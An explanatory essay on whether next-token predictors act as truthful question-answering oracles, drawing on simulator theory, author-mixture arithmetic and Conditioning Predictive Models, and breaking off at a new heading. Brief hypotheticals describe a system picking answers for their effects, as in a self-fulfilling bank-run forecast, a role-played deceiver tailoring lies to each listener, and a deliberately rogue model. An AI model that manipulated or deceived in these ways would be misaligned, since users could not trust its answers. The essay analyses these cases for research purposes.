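# When does a predictive language model behave like a question-answering oracle?

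## Predicting text, answering questions and what an oracle would do

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers make one by training a large neural network on a very large amount of text, and chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude start out this way. People who use those systems mostly want true answers to their questions. Predicting how a text continues is a different task from answering truthfully, though the two often produce the same words.

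### Next-token prediction and base models

The pieces of text are tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, gives the usual vocabulary as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and the training text as trillions of tokens. Most of that text comes from the web. In Dolma, a training collection of three trillion tokens that was released in full, 85.3% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, a web archive. Such a collection includes textbooks, forum arguments, fiction and advertising, and nobody has marked which of its sentences are true.

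During training, the network receives the start of a document and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. The log loss, −log p, measures how poor the prediction was, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit when p is one half, about 6.6 bits when p is one in a hundred, and zero when p is 1. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the network slightly to lower the loss.

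Average log loss is lowest when a model's forecasts match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that 70% of the documents with a certain opening continue with one word and 30% with another. The model then does best by giving the two words probabilities of exactly 70% and 30%. Likewise, if 30% of the writers who would produce a given text get a fact wrong, the best forecast gives the wrong version a probability of 30%.

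This stage produces a base model. To use one, a person supplies some opening text, called a prompt, and a program draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This process is called sampling, though the program can also take the most likely token every time. The program handles a question the same way as any other text. After "What is the capital of Australia?" the name of a city is one plausible continuation, but so is a second quiz question or a list of four options. Simulator theory starts from this fact and describes the model as a general engine for continuing text.

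A base model can still produce answers if the prompt makes answers the likely continuation. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the usual method in *The Persona Selection Model*. Developers format the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", put the request in the user's turn and sample the Assistant's turn. One early version placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the request. This is conditioning in the probability-theory sense, since the developer fixes part of the text and the model predicts what would follow given that part.

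### Post-training

Most people never use a base model, only one that has gone through post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines post-training as all training after the large-scale prediction of mainly web text. It takes two main forms.

In one method, people write or select good responses to many requests, and developers train the model to reproduce them. *RLSR* (2025) describes this training as still maximising the likelihood of the next token. The model therefore remains a predictor, but of a much narrower body of text.

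The other form uses reward. The model writes its own responses, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard method. Developers first train the model on example answers. The resulting model then writes several responses to each prompt, people rank them, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer. Finally, developers train the language model to score well with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy. A program can replace the reward model where it can check the response. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) mentions unit tests for code and exact-match checks. Developers often use both kinds of reward. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers of the model Trinity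 Large prefer checkable rewards where a task has an objective check and use a learned reward model where it has none.

After a model is trained on reward, its probabilities no longer have to match the frequencies of any text. Whether they move towards the truth depends on what is rewarded. An exact-match check on a sum rewards the correct sum. A reward model built from human rankings rewards the kind of answer raters liked, which can include fluent mistakes. A finding about a base model may therefore not carry over to an assistant, or vice versa.

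### What would count as an oracle

The word "oracle" comes from debates about much more powerful AI. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 15* summarise how the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes an oracle from two other kinds of AI in his book *Superintelligence*. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A sovereign is close to what most writers now call an agent, although Bostrom allows that an oracle could also be an agent that acts only by answering.

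Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, likewise define an Oracle AI as one that does not act in the world except by answering questions. A system that answered every question with a lie would fit that definition. Comparing oracles with text predictors requires a stricter definition, in which an oracle is a system whose only job is to answer the question it receives as truthfully as it can. Four tests make this definition concrete enough for experiments.

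1. The model answers the question posed, and not a similar question that is more common in its training text.
2. The answer does not depend on the implied author, the kind of writer who, judging by the context, is producing the text.
3. A fact does not change with the perceived asker, the person who seems to be asking, judging by stated facts, language or style.
4. The model does not choose its answer for the effects that the answer will have.

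Two invented cases show how a predictive model can fail to behave like an oracle. In the first, someone asks whether two kilograms of feathers weigh more than one kilogram of steel, and the model replies that they weigh the same, which is the answer to a well-known riddle but is wrong here. In the second, the model gives the correct boiling point of water at high altitude when the prompt looks like an encyclopaedia entry, but a wrong one when it looks like a hasty forum post. The model fails the test on authors because its answer changed with the apparent author while the fact stayed the same.

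A model can adapt its tone or level of detail to the asker and still pass the test on askers. If a child and a doctor both ask whether antibiotics cure influenza, the model might give the child two plain sentences and the doctor a paragraph on viruses and secondary infections, but it tells both that the answer is no. The model fails only if its factual answer changes with the asker, for instance if it tells someone who seems to want antibiotics that they work.

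To test whether a system chooses answers for their effects, suppose a customer asks whether a bank will fail this month, and a public "yes" would start a run on it. A system that answers "yes" because the announcement would make it come true fails the test, even though its accuracy record will look excellent. One proposal for removing that incentive is the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only for the accuracy of answers that nobody reads.

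None of the four tests measures accuracy. A model that gives everyone the same false answer in every setting passes the tests on authors and askers, and a model that lacks the relevant information can pass all four and still be wrong. Experiments therefore have to measure whether answers are true as well as whether they stay the same.

### Answers as a mixture of authors

One formula shows why a pure predictor tends to fail the test on authors. Let q be the question, c the rest of the context, a an answer and z the kind of author. Then

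P(a | q, c) = Σ_z P(z | q, c) × P(a | q, c, z)

The sum runs over all kinds of author. The first factor is the probability, given the question and its context, that an author of kind z is writing. The second is how often such an author would give answer a. The probability of an answer is therefore an average over kinds of author, with weights set by the question and its context.

Here is an invented example. A question circulates on the web, and two kinds of people write about it. Careful writers produce 30% of the relevant text and are right 95% of the time. Casual writers produce the other 70% and are right 40% of the time. A perfect predictor gives the right answer a probability of

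0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.565, or 56.5%.

Now put the same question into a context that raises the share of careful writers to 90%, perhaps by adding references and a sober heading. The result is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, or 89.5%.

Only the weights on the two kinds of writer have changed, while what each kind knows has stayed the same. By Bayes' rule, raising the weight on careful writers from 30% to 90% takes a context that is 21 times as likely to come from a careful writer as from a casual one. No context can raise the average above 95%, because an average of the two kinds of writer cannot exceed the higher of their two values.

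Training on text also penalises the model for giving the right answer a higher probability than its frequency in the documents. If only one wrong answer is in circulation, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 56.5% in the first context has an average log loss of 0.99 bits. A model that gave it 99%, as a well-informed oracle might, would have an average loss of 2.90 bits, because 43.5% of the documents give the wrong answer.

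How the answer is chosen also matters. In the first context, sampling gives the right answer 56.5% of the time, while always taking the most likely answer gives it every time. The second method gives the right answer whenever careful writers have more than about 18% of the weight, and the wrong answer whenever they have less. An experimenter who uses it can therefore miss a large shift in the weights, or mistake a small one for a complete reversal.

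The formula is a rule of probability, so it cannot be wrong, but the claim that trained networks do something like it, with the kind of author as the hidden variable, could be false. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used the same sum with a hidden "concept" in place of the author. In their example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, gave "Polish" the highest probability. On their account, the examples shift the weight towards one concept, biographies that go from name to nationality. They proved that, for an idealised model that fits its training text exactly, the weight on every other concept shrinks to zero under certain conditions as examples accumulate.

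Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, treated a language model as a weighted sum over personas, meaning characters with particular traits and beliefs, and tried to increase the weight of a chosen persona. They prompted the model with example statements that were much more likely under the target persona than under the model in general, because by Bayes' rule these should raise that persona's weight most. With three such examples, the base model GPT-J gave the persona's yes-or-no reply to 67.0% of test statements, compared with 58.4% with three random statements from the same persona. Llama-2-chat, which has had post-training, did so for 88.1% and 79.7%, respectively. Most of these statements express attitudes, so the result is evidence about the persona weights but provides little evidence about factual answers.

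The evidence on truthfulness is more indirect. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that truthful sources on the web share recognisable features, such as a formal style, and that a model can infer from context whether such a source is writing. The researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Alpaca, a model post-trained on example answers, while it processed a question. Before Alpaca began its answer, the best classifier predicted whether that answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of about 65%, which is only modestly better than guessing. The researchers think the signal probably reflects the question's style or a false assumption built into it.

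In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) use a toy setting to give one explanation of why training on prediction would produce such a signal. Each training text makes two claims. With probability ρ both are true, and otherwise both are random. A model that ignores the first claim can give a true second claim a probability of only about ρ. If the model instead uses the first claim to infer which type of text it is reading, it lowers its average prediction loss on the second by H(ρ) bits when there are very many possible claims, where H is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ρ. This reduction is a full bit when half the texts are truthful and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small networks trained on such texts first memorised the facts and later learned to separate true contexts from false ones.

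This applies only if real text is clustered in the same way. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article both carried the label "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence, because the label means that the article presents an event as not having happened, not that the writer was mistaken.

If the formula is roughly right, prediction and truth-telling coincide in two situations. In the first, nearly all the weight falls on authors who are right about the question. In the second, all kinds of author agree on the true answer, as they do about the capital of France, so the weights don't matter. The first is harder to arrange than it sounds, because a careful writer can still be wrong about a particular question. Someone who is reliable on history may repeat a popular mistake about nutrition. Authors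 can also agree on something false. If the careful and casual writers in the example were each right only 5% of the time, the right answer would get a probability of 5% however the two were weighted. Raising that probability would take a context that brings in some other kind of author, or training that rewards something other than matching the text.

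## The view that the model continues a document rather than answers

If a predictive model's answer is an average over the people who might have written it, then in one sense nobody is answering the question. Simulator theory builds on this idea. The pseudonymous writer janus set out the theory in *Simulators*, a September 2022 essay on the web forum LessWrong. It is primarily a theory of base models, because janus wrote before ChatGPT existed and drew mostly on long sessions with GPT-3.

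### The engine and its characters

Janus distinguishes the simulator, which is the trained network together with the sampling loop, from "simulacra", which are whatever appears in the text as the loop runs. Simulacra include personas, such as a doctor giving advice or a troll on a forum. People confuse the simulator with its simulacra when they talk about "what GPT-3 thinks". The simulator is comparable to the laws of physics, which govern both a student who passes an exam and a student who fails it. The failure doesn't show that the laws are faulty. Likewise, a wrong answer is a fact about the character who gave it, and the same network may produce a character who answers correctly if given a different opening text.

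The argument that the simulator itself is not an oracle is based on how developers train it. Log loss is lower for forecasts that match the documents, including their mistakes, so janus describes the aim of the training as realism rather than truth. Someone who types "Is this mushroom safe to eat?" may want a verdict, but the model still predicts which token follows those words.

During training, a base model only predicts documents that already exist, so it cannot lower its loss by making predictions that change what people do next. Janus infers that training gives a pure simulator no incentive to steer a conversation towards text that is easier to predict. A base model should therefore do well on the test about choosing answers for their effects, except when it is writing as a character who manipulates people.

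### The prediction orthogonality thesis

Janus's prediction orthogonality thesis holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. Janus derives this from the orthogonality thesis, an older claim in the philosophy of AI that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. If such agents are possible, and an outsider can in principle predict them, then a good enough predictor can reproduce the behaviour of each. For example, a network able to produce grandmaster chess should continue a beginner's game with a beginner's blunder, because a blunder is the more likely next move.

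The thesis assumes that training has produced a system that only predicts, which a low loss cannot establish. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, judge the thesis "basically right" and think that people can steer predictors towards many different ends, though with difficulty. If the thesis is right, a better predictor is not necessarily more truthful, because it gets better at imitating confident quacks as well as honest experts.

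A base model behaves like an oracle only when the continuation it predicts matches what an oracle would say. People try to meet this condition with prompts, for instance by opening with a list of correctly answered questions. Experimenters can check whether a prompt has worked only by using questions with known answers. The questions people would most like to put to an oracle don't have known answers, so the case for trusting the continuation has to come from an argument about which author the text implies.

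### An encyclopaedia with three kinds of author

That argument holds only if networks that learn from text alone can work out which author they are continuing. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this on a small scale with an imaginary encyclopaedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists ten propositions which that author believes. Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small recurrent network (an LSTM, an older design than current language models use) to predict them. No article was labelled with its author's type.

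Andreas then sampled new articles from the trained network. Of these, 31% fitted a type A author, 33% fitted a type B author and the remaining 36% fitted only type O. The network reproduced each type at roughly its true share of one third, rather than blending the three into one average author who mixes the sets in every article.

Suppose that the two sets are equally large and have nothing in common. (Andreas says only that they differ, but the stronger assumption simplifies the arithmetic.) Before an article starts, each type has a probability of one third. One proposition from set A rules out type B. A type A author is also twice as likely as a type O author to write it, so the odds become two to one in favour of type A. After five such propositions, they are 32 to one. A single proposition from set B would then prove that the author is type O.

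Andreas also used a linear classifier to identify the author's type from the network's internal state alone at the fifth token of an article. It was correct on 98% of new articles. On the assumptions above, and with one token per proposition, no method could beat about 97.9% on average, because one type O author in sixteen opens by chance with five propositions from the same set. If those assumptions are close to what Andreas used, the network had kept nearly all the information about the author that the text contained.

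Such a signal could still be a by-product that doesn't affect the predictions, so Andreas intervened on it. When he set the network's starting state to the average state from type A articles, the network generated type A statements 89% of the time and type O statements otherwise. The state therefore helps determine what the network writes.

The experiment shows that prediction alone can lead a network to infer a hidden author and write accordingly, even when the training text as a whole contradicts itself. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model as a whole to have a belief about any given claim, since beliefs exist only for the authors it is modelling in context. The experiment is much weaker evidence of how well real models do this, because three clearly defined types of author with fixed lists of beliefs are far easier to tell apart than the people who write on the web.

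The toy world's training text would also be the same if every proposition in set A were true and every one in set B false, or the other way round. The trained network would then be the same too, so nothing in it could distinguish the accurate writers from the inaccurate ones. Real text may offer some clues, for instance if accurate writers share a style, but this encyclopaedia is designed to have none.

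Andreas also cites some evidence from real text. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether a review was favourable. It predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy, and fixing it at either extreme controlled the sentiment of the reviews the network generated. But a reviewer's attitude to a product is much easier to detect than whether a writer has the facts right.

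Two samples from a GPT-3 model bear more directly on factual belief. In both, a character called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf drop in a vacuum chamber. When Pat is a physicist, Pat predicts that they will fall at the same rate. When Pat has never seen the demonstration, Pat expects the ball to land first, and a correction follows. The same model thus produced the right physics, a plausible wrong belief and the correction. But these samples were chosen as illustrations, and the model had already had some post-training. Andreas also shows a sample that no author with coherent beliefs would have written, in which the narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother's death but, two sentences later, remembers her always making it.

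### Role play

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied the theory to chat systems in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chat system built on a base model as playing the part set out in its opening text and adjusting it as the conversation goes on. They add that the comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor has studied one character in advance, whereas a language model has no single character fixed. At each point many characters fit the text so far, and every new sentence rules some of them out.

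Their illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I'm thinking of an object" has picked one. A language model need not have. It can produce each yes or no so as to fit the earlier answers, and name an object at the end that fits them all. If the user then has it generate the last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object. (A system could avoid this by writing the object down in a hidden note.)

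Tufino (2026), in *Demystifying the oracle*, built a ten-question version of the guessing game for physics classes and ran it with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The instructions told the model that it was thinking of an object but did not name one. In the first run, the model answered that the object was man-made and relatively small, and the game ended with a lamp. Tufino then repeated the size question 16 times with the same preceding conversation. The model answered yes 14 times and no twice, and continuing from one of the noes led to a car. The model's reasons ranged from "compact enough to be carried" to "typically too large", which hardly describe the same object, though even a player with a fixed object might waver over a phrase as vague as "relatively small". Gemini 2.5 Flash is post-trained, so post-training had not removed this behaviour. Tufino expects much less variation on standard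 physics problems, whose rules leave few plausible continuations.

Shanahan and colleagues also use role play to distinguish kinds of false answer. If the user regenerates a reply several times, a model that is making something up will give quite different answers. A model whose training text ends before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may instead say every time that France are the champions, as a well-informed person in 2018 would have. A model playing a deceiver may also be consistent within one conversation, but its story changes with the listener. Their example is a car dealer who lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. Regenerating a reply is therefore a useful check for invention, but it cannot separate a true answer from an honest mistake, since both are stable.

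Role play can explain any answer after the fact, because the model can be described as playing an expert when it is right and someone mistaken when it is wrong. The account makes predictions only where the context fixes the character independently of the answer. For example, a model that simulates people well should still match them after an experimenter rewords a question. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports a test of this with moral scenarios, and the models did not consistently match human responses to the reworded versions. Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, a model released as a simulator of human behaviour in experiments, correlated better with people than GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did. These results are good evidence against using the models as stand-ins for human subjects. They are weaker evidence against janus's claim, which concerned base models,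 because GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini are post-trained assistants. Shanahan and colleagues also limit their account to base models, and warn that reinforcement learning may break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters.

### Predictors and imitators

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting what someone will write can be much harder than writing it. A model may therefore need to be more capable than the people it simulates, which the word "simulator" can obscure. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. A writer who picks 89 and 97 can multiply them in a few seconds and put 8633 first. To predict "89" after reading "8633", a model has to factor the number, which is far harder than multiplication when the primes are large. Similarly, scientists who write up an experiment copy the result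 from their notes, while the model has to predict it.

Yudkowsky makes the same point about mistakes. Knowing you well enough to predict and act out your mistakes does not make an actress as error-prone as you are. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, that it would be surprising if the resulting systems thought like humans, and that "simulator" is the wrong word for them.

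The argument refutes the view that training on human text caps a model at human ability. Janus doesn't hold that view, and under the prediction orthogonality thesis the limit is the model's own power. As for how such a model works internally, critics of Yudkowsky's essay reply that we can infer little about what a network of limited size will learn from what would lower its loss. Learning to factor large numbers would help predict very few documents, so a network may do better to spread its probability over plausible digits and use its capacity elsewhere.

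Simulator theory needs only the claim that the text develops as if the simulated writer were producing it. Some readers have taken it as a stronger claim about internal workings, that the network contains a small running copy of the writer, which would be hard to believe of a model doing arithmetic. The label *next-token predictor* has the same ambiguity. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that the phrase confuses levels of description, because at the level where an AI predicts tokens, a human predicts the next piece of sense data. Describing people this way leaves open how they think.

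The comparison with an actress matters most for truthfulness. A model that can predict exactly where an author will go wrong may well contain the information needed to answer correctly, in which case its false answer is a poor guide to what it could have said. But it may not contain that information. A network can learn that people often write that bulls hate the colour red simply because the sentence is common, without representing the fact that bulls can barely see red.

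### From the next token to a long text

Greenblatt (2023), in *Two problems with 'Simulators' as a frame*, would also drop the word "simulator", partly because it suggests one definite simulated world. He gave OpenAI's code-davinci-002 the opening of a news story from New York in which the politician John McCain had been seen tending bar at a seedy nightclub. From a few quick samples, he estimates that the model assigned about 90% probability to the text coming from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper. The prompt still left the writer and publication date uncertain, so the model's forecast is an average over the possible writers and dates. Defenders of the theory accept this and say they always meant a range of possible worlds that narrows as the text grows.

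Greenblatt's other objection is more serious, since it concerns whether good prediction produces good simulations at all. He imagines adding to a language model one token that never occurs in real text. The altered model gives this token a probability of 1% at each step until it appears, then generates nothing else. This increases the loss on real documents by only about 0.0145 bits per token, because the model gives every real token 99% of its former probability. But when the model generates 1,000 tokens, the chance that the added token appears is 99.996%. The text after that point is worthless, and the designer could have chosen any other text to follow the token without changing the loss on real documents.

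In another example, the rogue behaviour does not increase the training loss. Suppose that every document begins with a 30-token cryptographic hash of the 30 random tokens that follow it. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text and practically impossible to reverse. The model therefore cannot make the two halves match when it writes, but it can check afterwards whether they match. A mismatch shows that the model is reading its own output. No training document contains a mismatch, so training has not constrained what the model does after one.

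Greenblatt grants that the gap disappears for a perfect predictor, whose output would have exactly the same distribution as its training text, but no real model is perfect. The constructed models are deliberately perverse, though, and show only that a low loss does not rule out such behaviour. As practical evidence, he notes that models fall into repetitive loops that human writers avoid, but he is unsure whether this is the same phenomenon.

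A milder version of the problem can arise without a rogue token. In the earlier example of careful and casual writers, the right answer had a probability of 56.5%. Suppose that one document contains two such questions, and that the model happens to sample a wrong answer to the first. That answer is now part of the text, so it counts as evidence about the implied author. By Bayes' rule, the weight on careful writers falls from 30% to about 3.4%, and the probability of a right answer to the second question falls to 41.9%. If the first answer had been right, the probability of a right answer to the second would have risen to 67.7%.

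This calculation assumes that the model treats its own earlier words like anyone else's. That may be true only of base models, since Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) report in *From Simulation to Enaction* that post-trained models recognise and react to their own generations. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay goes further and considers ChatGPT a typical oracle of less than superhuman intelligence. In their persona selection model, researchers at Anthropic instead describe post-training as the selection of a character.

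### The world behind the author

Hubinger and colleagues find it implausible that a capable model would represent only people, though talk of implied authors can suggest this. What people write depends on their surroundings. For example, knowing the reporter isn't enough to predict a match report well, because most of its content depends on the match. They compare the training text to footage from a camera. An event reaches the text through the people who write about it, the sites that publish them, and the programs that gather and filter the pages. A good predictor has to model both the event and this route. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to model a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, because extra detail brings diminishing returns.

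Such a model has to estimate the date of the document it is continuing, among other things. In the World Cup example, even a model trained on plenty of text from 2023 might name France as champions if the page looks like it was written in 2019.

Hubinger and colleagues offer this picture as a hypothesis and list rivals to it, including that a language model is a loose collection of rules of thumb. Andreas describes 2021 experiments by Li and colleagues that give the picture some support. They gave language models text adventures and simple laboratory procedures, and trained linear classifiers to recover the condition of the objects in the story from the models' internal states. Accuracy reached 97%, even for facts that the text implied without stating. When the researchers edited the internal state for a beaker to make it empty, the models never went on to write an instruction to pour it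 out. So these models tracked objects in addition to authors, at least in small closed worlds. Andreas also cites tests in which models had particular trouble tracking what a text describes when it contains negations.

Janus also wrote about the processes behind a text, not just the person typing, so this is more a correction to loose talk of role play than to the original theory. The difference matters a great deal to someone who wants an oracle. A model that represented only authors could give no better answer than the best of them would, whereas one that also estimates the state of the world may hold information that none of the likely authors would write down. But it still predicts what the author will write. Such a model could assign near certainty to a factory having poisoned a river and still write that the water is clean when it continues the company's press release.

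## The view that the right prompt turns a predictor into an oracle

If you want to know whether a river is safe, a company's press release is a poor text for a model to continue, but the same model could continue a court judgment or a toxicologist's notes instead. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues assume a powerful model that only predicts, and look for opening text whose most likely continuation is the answer a person needs. If this works, people can use what the model has learned without first working out how to extract it from the model's internal states. Their running example is research on AI alignment, which aims to get AI systems to do what people intend, but they expect the same difficulties with any equally hard question.

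### From text back to its causes

They take the camera comparison from Paul Christiano and colleagues, who imagined a model that predicts the footage from a camera in a vault containing a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the lens, the footage can look the same as if the diamond were still there. For a language model, the camera corresponds to the whole process by which events lead to training text, and no prompt can draw out information that could never have reached the text through that process.

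A prompt is then like a new stretch of footage. The model infers which states of the world would most likely have produced it, and predicts what the camera would record next. If o is the observed text, s a state of the world and a the continuation, then

P(a | o) = Σ_s P(s | o) × P(a | o, s)

This is the earlier sum over authors, except that each s now also covers the author's surroundings and the route by which the text reached the collection. Hubinger and colleagues call the step from o to s back inference. It can run backwards in time. For example, news that someone digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow implies that the treasure was there yesterday. When a reader of the online version called this picture extremely strong, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues replied that they don't expect a network to carry out literal back inference, and that they meant it as a way of thinking about what a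 predictor might do.

A model's inferences from a prompt depend on the information it already has. Suppose the prompt reveals that Evan Hubinger, the paper's first author, has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up there might infer that there had been an earthquake. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore lead a model with more information to a quite different inference.

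A prompt also conditions the model only on what a document shows, not on what is true. Hubinger and colleagues call this an observation conditional. Suppose a prompt asks about the river and includes a laboratory report with a low mercury reading. A clean river would explain the report, but so would a faulty instrument or a bribed laboratory, and the model has to spread its probability over all of these. Adding "the following report is accurate" at the top doesn't rule out the other explanations, because the model is then only conditioned on a report with those words above it.

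### A full solution, according to its title

Hubinger and colleagues tried the approach on text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, always taking the most likely token. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated text saying that there is unfortunately no single solution and recommending defining a system's goals and including ethical considerations. They then put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the same title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. This time the model generated text saying that the report "presents a full solution" and describing its contents.

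The label had the expected effect. Papers with grand titles usually disappoint, while a technical report from specialists is more likely to make, or at least claim to make, a real attempt. But the second continuation contains no solution either, only a promise of "a set of principles and strategies" that it never names. Hubinger and colleagues say that they had obtained a prediction of an article that claims to solve the problem, and couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt. It need not have been, because the model predicts what such a report would contain, so even a good idea would be a bad prediction if nobody at ARC would have had it.

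An invented example shows how little a title can do. Suppose that one paper in 10,000 on some hard problem solves it. Every paper that succeeds says so in its title, and so do 1% of those that fail. Among papers with such a title, the share that contain a solution is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 1%.

The title makes a solution about a hundred times as likely, but the odds against one are still a hundred to one. A perfect predictor would therefore nearly always continue with a failed attempt, even if it had all the information needed to write a successful one.

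These two samples are also weak evidence about base models, because text-davinci-003 had post-training, which may have encouraged cautious openings or attempts at a solution. The base model davinci mostly repeated itself at the same setting, though it too seemed not to predict a real solution under the bare title. An earlier draft of the paper used a future date in place of the ARC label. The researchers dropped that example when further tests left them unsure that the effect was real.

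### Solved questions and clever AIs

People who use base models rely on the same principle in few-shot prompting, a common method that puts several solved questions before the new one. In the earlier example, careful writers are right 95% of the time and casual writers 40% of the time, and casual writers produce 70% of the text. Five right answers in a row are (0.95 / 0.40)⁵, or about 76, times as likely to come from a careful writer as from a casual one. They raise the weight on careful writers from 30% to 97%, and the probability of a right answer to the sixth question from 56.5% to 93.4%.

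This assumes that one writer answers all six questions and that the first five are hard enough to distinguish the two kinds of writer. If those five are about the capitals of large countries, which both kinds know, the weights on the two kinds hardly change, and the examples establish little more than the quiz format.

A dialogue transcript, such as the fourteen sample conversations in the early Assistant prompt, sets both the format and the character. Some prompts also describe the character, for instance by saying that a very clever AI replies to each question. Under an observation conditional, this description selects documents whose authors describe an AI as very clever. Those authors also write the AI's replies. Some are novelists, who can call a character a genius without being able to write a genius's proof, so the description may increase the replies' confidence more than their accuracy.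 It can still make obviously stupid replies less likely.

Hubinger and colleagues object to such prompts for another reason. A predictor that continues a line beginning "AI:" is predicting what an AI would write, and that AI might not be trustworthy. They would rather have the model predict what capable people would write. They also count fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as a form of conditioning, which matters more for post-trained assistants.

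### Parody, and evidence that looks like a prompt

Given the title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", a predictor may continue it as a serious book or as an April Fools' Day post. Hubinger and colleagues propose adding details that would be unlikely if the text were a joke. The prompt could show the book still online days later, with detailed technical reviews, coverage in reliable newspapers and cryptographically signed endorsements. This should make parody less likely, since few jokers go to such trouble. But it doesn't help against an explanation that would produce all the same evidence, and each added detail makes the combination rarer.

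A prompt that combines details which rarely occur together may look like a prompt instead of a real page. Training data includes text that people wrote for language models, so "somebody is prompting a model" can become a better explanation of the page than "all of this happened". The model might then predict a longer prompt instead of an answer. Hubinger and colleagues consider using a second model to filter out prompts it can recognise as fake, but that model would have to be at least as good at detecting fakes as the first. They doubt that disguising prompts can work in general, because some things, such as the prime factors of a huge number, are much easier to check than to produce.

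They put more hope in a model that recognises when it is being prompted but still predicts what would follow if the prompt were a real observation. They are unsure whether training produces such a model, because that depends on how networks generalise. They note that companies have a commercial reason to solve this, since a model that merely extends prompts is useless. Post-trained assistants do answer instead of extending the prompt, but the training that made them do so may also have made them something other than pure predictors.

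### Documents from the future

Another way to make a strong answer less surprising is to give it a later date, since a result that would be astonishing today might be ordinary in 2050. But a model that has only seen documents from the past may treat a page dated 2050 as written now by someone imagining 2050. Hubinger and colleagues call this predicting a counterfactual present, and suspect that GPT-3.5 did it. Even when the prompt set a later date, the model tended to use "today" for the actual present. When they asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic, it often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date.

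But the model's judgements were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted a report of success in the US midterm elections in years without midterms, and a report of snow in New York in July. So the test is weak evidence that the model had any consistent representation of future documents.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the year a model states when asked with the year its verb tenses imply. They measured the implied year by giving models openings such as "In 2019 there" and finding the first year for which a present or future verb was more likely than a past one. In 13 base models, the implied year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. A system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a chat, changed the stated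 year to a chosen target in 94.6% of cases, but changed the implied year to that target in only 1.7%.

A document written in 2040 would say "In 2035 there was", but a model that only repeats that the year is 2040 may still write "In 2035 there will be". Verb tense is a narrow measure, and a text's content might shift more easily than its grammar, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that a date in the prompt moves the whole prediction to that date. Fine-tuning on text with shifted years did little better, since the implied year matched the target in one of eight models.

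Hubinger and colleagues suggest two changes to training. The first is to present documents in chronological order, so that the model always predicts later text from earlier text. They acknowledge that short time steps would train the model to predict the next day rather than the next decade, while long ones would provide very few examples. The second is to attach the real date and web address to every training document, and then prompt the model with a future date in the same format.

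Recent systems use dates mainly to exclude text written after a given time. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models of 1.3 billion parameters each, trained from scratch on text with strict yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. A researcher can ask the 2013 model about 2014 knowing that its training data contains no later text. *TiMoE* (2025) describes separate networks trained on text from different periods. Given the date of a question, the system uses only the networks whose training text is no later than that date. A question dated 2050 would therefore use all of them, though none was trained on text from 2050. Such designs are useful for testing forecasts, but a strict cutoff only excludes later text and does not make a model project the world forward.

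Settling for an altered present also limits the model to predicting what somebody could plausibly write now, even if it is able to do better. If the prompt asks for something nobody could plausibly write now, a stranger explanation for the prompt becomes more likely.

### Text that another AI might have written

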